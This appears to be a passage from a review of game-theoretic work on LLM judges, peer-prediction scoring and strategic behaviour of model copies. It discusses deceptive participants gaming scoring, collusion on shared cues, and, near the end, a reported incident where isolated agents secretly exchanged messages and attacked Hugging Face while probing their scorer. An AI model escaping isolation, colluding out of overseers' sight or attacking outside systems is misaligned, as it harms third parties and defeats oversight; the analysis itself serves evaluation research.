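When the judge commits to an answer first, the generator also has a new best response: predict the judge's answer and repeat it. That answer is right only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou saw this effect when judges picked the best of 16 programs. Answering first reduced the gap between acceptance and accuracy from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

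*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined 24 default judge set-ups from eight widely used evaluation toolkits. None made the judge commit to an answer, and nine used the kind of instruction that had failed in Zhou's test.

Gozel then had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests visible during the search. A separate set of hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

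| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the winning program joined the intervals 1–2 and 3–4 even though they don't touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. In the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations. Both runs with the ordinary judge were producing fully correct programs again by the last round. One run with the judge that answered first ended with programs that passed two thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own program, but their average score was 0.99.

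Gozel also asked each judge to solve each task three times. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once. Its perfect record on intervals after committing may therefore be partly luck, since a different attempt could have committed it to a wrong answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 wrong programs out of 96.

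The experiment was small, with four tasks and only two runs of the main conditions, and Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start on two of the tasks. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the probe takes only a few calls per task, so a developer with some hidden tests can check whether a judge is competent before relying on its answers.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts others

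A judge that answers first must be able to solve the problem and tell whether two answers match. *Peer prediction*, which requires neither ability, collects answers from several systems and rewards each answer for helping an observer predict the others. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a voting method in which models rank one another's answers, but it does not guarantee that ranking honestly benefits them.

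Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu described in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023). One participant is the *source*, another is the *target*, and a third model is the *expert*. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

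log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's scores as a source add up over all targets and experts. The expert's score is the sum of the two logarithms, which is highest on average when the expert reports its true probabilities.

Suppose two reviewers, the source and the target, judge whether programs are safe, and half of the programs are. Each reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both are honest, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expert therefore raises its probability for the target's verdict from 0.5 to 0.82 when the source gives the same verdict, and lowers it to 0.18 otherwise. Using base-2 logarithms, the source scores log(0.82/0.5) = 0.71 when they agree and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.47 when they disagree, for an average of 0.32. If the target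 stayed honest, the source would average −0.38 by always saying "safe" and −1.08 by reversing its verdicts.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium among players with private information who each maximise their expected payoff given what they know. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. A participant is honest if it reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong.

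The proof first shows that honesty is an equilibrium. When everyone else is honest, the expert predicts best from the source's true answer, so any change the source makes can only lower its expected score. The proof then compares equilibria using the fact that the average score equals the *mutual information* between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. By the data processing inequality, altering an answer can't make it more informative about something else. Participants therefore can't raise the mutual information above its honest level by altering their own answers.

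The theorem assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers before they see any. Models with different training data will not satisfy this exactly. A second theorem allows different priors if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium. With four possible answers, both of the theorem's limits on disagreement set to 1, and at most 0.1 to gain from lying, the theorem requires almost 1,500 participants and as many experts for 95 per cent confidence.

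### Training and evaluation with a very small expert

The experiments used far smaller groups. In the training test, Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The second step restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

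They gave the same model an honest prompt and a deceptive one, and checked which answer scored higher. With an expert of 360 million parameters, the honest answer scored higher on 80 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 72 per cent for Mistral-7B. Other pairings did worse. When Qwen2.5-3B was the expert for Qwen2.5-7B, the honest answer scored higher on only 44 per cent of questions.

The next table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. A value of 0 means no relationship.

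| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Direct judging worked better with larger models, while peer prediction worked best with small experts. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict much of the target's answer without the source, whereas a weak expert depends on it, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's prediction more. This explains why the signal would weaken with larger experts, but not why it would become negative. The theorem doesn't predict the pattern either, because it assumes an expert that knows the true probabilities.

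All the correlations for individual answers are low. When Qiu and colleagues averaged over whole subjects, the correlation was 0.80 within mathematics, 0.02 within the humanities and −0.56 within general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on questions with known answers.

### Other equilibria and coordinated answers

Peer prediction has more than one equilibrium. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), participants in the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, could score at least as well in uninformative equilibria as in the honest one. Later designs reduce this problem. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues have several models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of models, they multiply the share of cases in which both say yes by the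 share in which both say no. They then subtract the share in which only the first says yes multiplied by the share in which only the second does. They do this on two separate sets of questions and multiply the two results. Under their assumptions, honesty is a dominant strategy.

We can compare both scores for the two reviewers. In each row, both reviewers follow the same rule, which the expert knows.

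| Reviewers' rule | Qiu and colleagues' score | Chen and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| Always say "safe" | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse every verdict | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| Follow a shared cue that the expert can't see | 1.00 | 0.063 |

Under both scores, a judge gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Reversing every verdict scores the same as answering honestly, because the reports contain the same information under different labels. Schoenebeck and Yu's result has the same exception.

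The last row shows a more serious problem. Suppose both reviewers see the program's file name and say "safe" if it has an even number of letters. They always agree, so each report predicts the other perfectly and both earn more than they would by honest work. If one follows the file name, the other does best to follow it too, so honesty is no longer dominant. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume each participant bases its report only on its own judgement.

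Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every scoring rule that uses only the participants' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how their information is distributed. Under any such rule, if careful evaluation takes effort, there are situations in which all participants prefer to report an irrelevant cue that takes no effort to observe. For example, students grading one another's essays could all base their grades on length.

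In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested how such cues affect language models. In their method, a critic model judges whether two answers come from the same source document, and the answers are scored by how reliably it can tell. Changes such as inserted tags and repeated patterns raised the scores in all four tests on summaries of online stories. The method still distinguished pairs of faithful answers from mixed pairs, scoring 0.71 to 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The same model scored 0.46 to 0.51 when it judged quality without the source. They did not test systems that deliberately maximise their overlap with others.

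Deceptive participants can also support one another. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, Qiu and colleagues found that deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when half were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant scored higher overall by answering honestly than by joining the deceivers. The equilibrium theorem concerns each participant's choice between honesty and deception, but a developer who ranks the answers would still sometimes pick a deceptive one. In the training test, three of the four participants were honest.

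Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating, by making the same salient choice. *More than Independent* (2026) examines this kind of collusion and finds that seeing what other copies have done raises its rate.

### When systems make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *JuryProbe* (2026) also found that the failures of judges without a reference answer were correlated, at 0.40 and 0.37 in its two main tests. Shared weights are one cause of such correlations.

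A judge that answers first will still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose both solve 93 of 100 problems and give the same wrong answers to the other seven. The judge then accepts all seven wrong answers, even though it is 93 per cent accurate. Zhou's limit on false positives still holds, but the relevant accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong, which here is zero.

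Under peer prediction, shared mistakes raise the score. If the two reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time but always make the same errors, they always agree and each scores 1 instead of 0.32. If one of them then learns to give the right verdict every time, it agrees with the other only 90 per cent of the time, and its average score falls to 0.53.

If the improved reviewer can also predict its peer's mistakes, it scores higher by repeating them. An expert that expects honesty assigns a probability of 0.9 to a matching verdict, so a reviewer that always matches scores log(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that each participant's only information is its own answer. A strong model among weaker ones may be able to work out both the right answer and the usual wrong one.

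### Comparing some answers with a trusted one

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method for developers who can obtain a few trusted evaluations. The developer compares a random share of the reports with trusted evaluations and rewards agreement. All other reports earn a fixed amount. A participant's reward then doesn't depend on its peers' reports, so it has no reason to predict or imitate them.

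Careful work is a dominant strategy if the checking rate *p* times the extra reward it earns when checked is greater than the effort it takes. The writer in the inspection game gave up 2 by working carefully and lost 3 if caught, so *p* must be greater than 2/3, the same threshold the reviewer had to meet as a Stackelberg leader.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the general-purpose methods they knew of, peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, even though it adds information from the unchecked reports. Rewarding agreement makes it more attractive for judges to coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to observe. The developer therefore needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as the simple method needs to make honesty a dominant strategy.

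The trusted evaluations may contain errors, but careful answers have to match them more often than answers based on cues that take little effort to spot. If the evaluations came from a language model that makes the same mistakes as the generator, this condition would fail on the questions where the developer needs it to hold.

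## Which assumptions of equilibrium analysis do language models break?

The guarantees for honest judging failed when judges shared mistakes, because the theorems assume that each judge forms its own opinion. Equilibrium analysis usually assumes that payoffs are known and fixed, that each player chooses a best response, that players choose independently, and that each player has correct beliefs about the others' policies. Language models depart from all four of these assumptions. These departures are separate from the failure of training to converge, since most of the evidence comes from models that have finished training and are given a game's rules in a prompt.

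### Payoffs that change with the prompt

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running Gemini Pro play games lasting several rounds. In one example, two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm that produces *x* earns *x* × (15 − total output). The best response to a rival's output of *y* is (15 − *y*)/2, so in the Nash equilibrium both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn 28.1, but either could earn 31.6 if it alone raised its output to 5.625. Since the agents know which round is the last, backward induction predicts an output of 5 in every round.

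Both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. In their written reasoning, they appealed to fairness. In the final round of a longer run, an agent went back to its exact best response.

Yao and colleagues model this by changing each agent's payoff to its own payoff plus the other's multiplied by a weight *θ*, minus a penalty for unequal outputs. When an agent produces 4 and the other produces 5, producing slightly more would raise the agent's own payoff at a rate of 2 and lower the other's at a rate of 5. It therefore has no reason to change if *θ* = 2/5. By the fifth round, *θ* has risen to 1. But a weight chosen separately to fit each action describes that action and does not predict the next one. Yao and colleagues also give rules for how the weights change, which they fitted to the agents'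 reasoning and moves in these same experiments.

The prompts explain much of the cooperation. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round converged to the Nash equilibrium. The cooperative prompt printed in the paper, for a game about sharing network capacity, told agents to aim for low bids, match an opponent's low bid and punish a high one. The experiment shows that a prompt can change which game a model plays, but it is weaker evidence that models choose fair outcomes without such instructions.

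Language models can also break the assumption that the scale of payoffs doesn't matter. In equilibrium analysis, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves all best responses unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Cooperation varied with the factor, the model and the prompt's language (English or Vietnamese), and the agents drifted towards defection near the end. The paper's payoff table and text are inconsistent about which option counts as cooperation, so the direction of these effects is less certain than that they exist.

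### Choices that are not best responses

In many games, equilibrium requires a player to randomise at a rate that depends only on the opponent's payoffs. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with a version of matching pennies, in which *k* is a prize for the row player:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

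The column player is indifferent between its actions only if the row player plays top with probability 1/2. The row player should therefore keep that probability however large *k* is, while the column player plays left with probability 1/*k*.

Six recent models did not follow this rule. With *k* = 8 and reasoning switched on, they chose top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies, close to the 96 per cent of people who did so in a 2001 experiment. The models sometimes found the equilibrium but still did not follow it. In all 16 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the right probabilities, then argued for one action. In one reply, the model wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose top.

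Both actions earn the same against an opponent that plays its equilibrium policy, so a single choice of this kind is not a mistake. It becomes a mistake when every run of the model makes the same choice and an opponent notices. Foster also told the models to choose actions with given probabilities, outside any game. When the probabilities were unequal, models that reasoned first almost always took the more likely action. Such a model, told to review two thirds of the work, would therefore review nearly all of it.

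Access to a random-number generator largely solved this second problem but only partly the first. In the game, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used the generator often enough that an opponent gained no detectable advantage. The other four models used it too rarely or settled on the wrong probabilities, and an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium.

*Quantal response equilibrium* replaces exact best responses with noisy ones. In the usual version, the probability that a player chooses an action with expected payoff *v* is proportional to *e*^(*βv*), where *β* is the player's precision. At *β* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *β* grows the player's choice approaches a best response. In equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities.

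This correctly predicts the direction of Foster's result. With *k* = 8 and *β* = 1, the row player chooses top 84 per cent of the time and the column player chooses left 33 per cent. But if both players have the same precision, no value of *β* makes the row player choose top more than about 85 per cent of the time. Matching the models' behaviour requires a separate precision for each role, even though one model plays both. A fixed precision also predicts that higher stakes change behaviour. If all prizes in this example were ten times as large, the row player would choose top only about 60 per cent of the time. In the experiment, a tenfold increase moved no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points.

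*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that restating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides the fitted precision by 100. The fitted number also combines the model's preferences with its sampling temperature, which controls how random its text is. A precision measured in one game is therefore a poor guide to another unless the payoffs and settings are comparable.

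*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) fitted the standard version to twelve simple games played by people and by six OpenAI models. The misfit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the song experiment, averaged 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of models. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they played repeatedly and could learn, while the models made one-shot decisions. But the theory fitted the models badly even though its precision was chosen to match the same data.

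### Equilibrium between prompts

Another approach treats the person or program that writes the prompt as the player. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) represents the model as a fixed function that turns a prompt into a distribution over actions. Two prompts are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to another prompt. If there are finitely many prompts and players may choose among them at random, an equilibrium always exists.

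If every available prompt makes the reviewer's model either check everything or pass everything, the developer can still achieve the equilibrium rate by using a prompt that makes it check everything two thirds of the time. But if the developer and the writer must each choose one prompt and keep it, no equilibrium exists, because one side can always do better by switching. Zhu also proves that, against a fixed opponent, the best prompt never does better than the best unrestricted policy, because prompts can produce only some of the possible policies.

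Researchers can use this concept to make predictions if they first measure how the model responds to each prompt, then use those measurements to forecast a game the model has not yet played. If they infer the responses from the game itself, they only redescribe the result. Zhu illustrates the concept with examples but does not test such forecasts. The approach still assumes that whoever chooses the prompts knows their effects and picks the best prompt.

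### Copies that choose alike

A Nash equilibrium allows players to randomise, but each must do so independently. Copies of one model share weights, so their choices can match even if they never communicate and, unlike in the herding experiments, can't see one another's answers.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching another player or differing from one. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

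| Reward | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive in both directions, so the similarity of their answers isn't just a fixed habit. They were much better than people at giving matching answers and much worse at giving different ones. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but hardly affected the results. Different models gave the same answer 36 per cent of the time when they had no incentive to match or differ, still well above the rate for people.

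Ballestero and colleagues prove that two users who give the same deterministic algorithm the same input get the best possible payoff when they need to match and the worst possible when they need to differ. Randomness would help them differ, because a player that picks uniformly among *n* options differs from any opponent with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. Raising the temperature reduced agreement between copies, but even at extreme settings the models remained worse than people at differing.

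The standard concept for linked choices is *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, given what its instruction implies about the others. This is stricter than the coarse version discussed with training, where a player must decide whether to disobey before it hears its instruction.

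Suppose the mediator in the earlier game of Chicken tells both drivers to swerve 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it tells one driver, chosen with equal probability, to dare and the other to swerve. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so obeying yields 4 and disobeying yields 3. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 3/4, so obeying yields 2.5 on average and daring yields 2. Both therefore obey and average 2.8, slightly more than the 2.67 they would get in the equilibrium where each randomises separately.

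Copies of a model that share weights can make correlated choices without a mediator, but the result need not be a correlated equilibrium. If the copies always act alike in Chicken, they either both dare or both swerve, and in either case each would gain by switching if the other did not. To do better, they need a signal that gives them different instructions, such as a role label in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues combine correlated and quantal response equilibrium by allowing players to gain slightly from disobeying an instruction. The limit on this gain is a separate adjustable number for each action. The theory predicts the most random distribution that meets these limits. It reduced the average misfit from 0.009 to 0.004 for people, but only from 0.243 to 0.235 for pairs of models. In a game with two actions per player, it uses four adjustable numbers to match a distribution with only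 three free ones. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as in-sample fit, and the theory has not yet been shown to predict new games.

### One update changes every copy

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. But when a model trains by playing against itself, each update changes both players' policies. The same would happen if two garages used agents that were copies of one model.

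In the Prisoner's Dilemma used for programs that read each other, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If a copy cooperates with probability *p* and its opponent with probability *r*, the copy's average payoff is 3*r* − *p*. The copy gains 0.1 if *p* falls by 0.1 and *r* stays the same. But if an update to the shared weights lowers both by 0.1, each copy loses 0.2.

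Training may make that update anyway. If the developer rewards each action with the payoff of the copy that took it, reinforcement learning compares cooperation and defection against the opponent's current behaviour. Defection always scores higher, so the copies end up in mutual defection, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the developer instead rewards each action with the copies' total payoff, cooperation scores higher, because it adds 3 to the total and subtracts only 1.

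Nash equilibrium may therefore correctly predict where self-play ends up, but it doesn't show whether a change to the shared weights would benefit the copies. Answering that question requires treating the weights as a single player, as the first section did with the company that advises many clients.

### Beliefs that experience doesn't correct

A *self-confirming equilibrium* requires less of the players' beliefs than a Nash equilibrium does. Each player responds optimally to its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes while the players follow their policies. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if a player did something else.

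Suppose the writer from the first example believes that the reviewer checks everything, while the reviewer believes, correctly, that the writer is always careful. The writer works carefully, and the reviewer passes everything without checking. If the writer sees only whether its work was accepted, it can't tell that its belief is wrong, because careful work would also pass a check. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the writer could get 3 instead of 1 by working quickly. It lasts until the writer submits one piece of quick work and sees it accepted.

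*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) extends the idea to players whose model of the world may be wrong altogether. A player judges an action it hasn't taken using the beliefs it formed from the action it did take.

A real incident shows how such a belief can persist. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the messages and the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

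Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the answers another way, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted, so it could not learn the result and tell the others. The false belief therefore persisted and motivated much of the group's work.

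Self-confirming equilibrium describes this obstacle well, but not the whole episode. In an equilibrium, behaviour has settled, but these agents kept changing their plans for four days. Some also realised that they didn't know how the scoring worked and tried to find out.

### When agents acted for one another

Those attempts often put an agent's own task at risk. METR found that the group's progress often depended on agents that took this risk to get information for others, and that some ended or broke their own runs doing so. Explicit trades were rare, and METR noticed no agents free-riding on the shared work. Duclaux and colleagues cite the incident as cooperation that appeared irrational for the individual agent, and ask what could sustain it.

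Many of the sacrifices were smaller than they look. Agents asked to volunteer often had little computing budget left or believed that the scorer would reject them anyway. One with a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped its own experiment shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task greater than the likely benefit.

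Such a decision can require very little concern for others. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of success, and giving it up would raise the chances of 500 others by 1 percentage point each. Volunteering is worthwhile if the agent values another's success at more than 0.2 per cent of its own. If its own chance were 50 per cent, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

The agents may therefore have put some value on one another's success, or treated the whole group as the player. Some may have deferred to the agents that organised the work and sometimes applied pressure. The agents' written reasoning contains examples that fit each explanation. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Interest in the scorer was also a more common motive for the attack itself than concern for others. Among 100 agents that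 joined at the attack's peak, an AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21, although METR did not check these labels in detail.

### What equilibrium analysis can still do

Some results don't depend on how the other player behaves. A reviewer that checks everything gets −1 whether the writer is strategic, confused or a copy of the reviewer. In the naming game, the guarantee for choosing uniformly at random holds against any opponent that can't predict the draw. These worst-case bounds hold only if the player carries out its own policy, so a language model that needs to randomise should get its random numbers from ordinary software.

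The loss from noisy choices can also be bounded. A player with precision *β* and *n* options loses at most ln(*n*)/*β* on average compared with its best option, given its beliefs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses this kind of bound in a model where several AI advisers compete to influence a user. The user chooses by quantal response and, at reasonable precision, does nearly as well as with exact best responses.

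Equilibrium analysis can also guide the design of incentives, provided the design leaves room for mistakes. The reviewer's best commitment against an ideal writer was to check just over two thirds of the work. At that rate, the writer gains almost nothing by being careful, so a noisy writer works quickly about half of the time and the reviewer gets −1.33. We can calculate a better checking rate for writers of different precision:

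| Writer's precision *β* | Best checking rate | Share of quick work | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 8% | −0.88 |
| 20 | 74% | 2% | −0.75 |
| Exact best response | just over 67% | 0% | −0.67 |

The theory might also fit better as models become more capable. Some evidence supports this for games in which the equilibrium is a single action for each player. In one game with three actions per player, Zhao and colleagues found that three pairings within the GPT-5 family chose the equilibrium 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Some stronger models also did better in the naming game. When copies of a model were rewarded for giving different answers, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 12 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

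The evidence is less encouraging when the equilibrium requires randomness. Reasoning made the models Foster tested more predictable. Qwen3.8's average error in following given probabilities rose from 9 to 18 percentage points when it could reason first. Foster did not test any of the largest models, which may be better at recognising when they need a random number.

Greater capability also doesn't determine what a model values. The agents in the July incident included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. Their reasoning shows that they could weigh the risk to their own task against the benefit to others, and many still volunteered.
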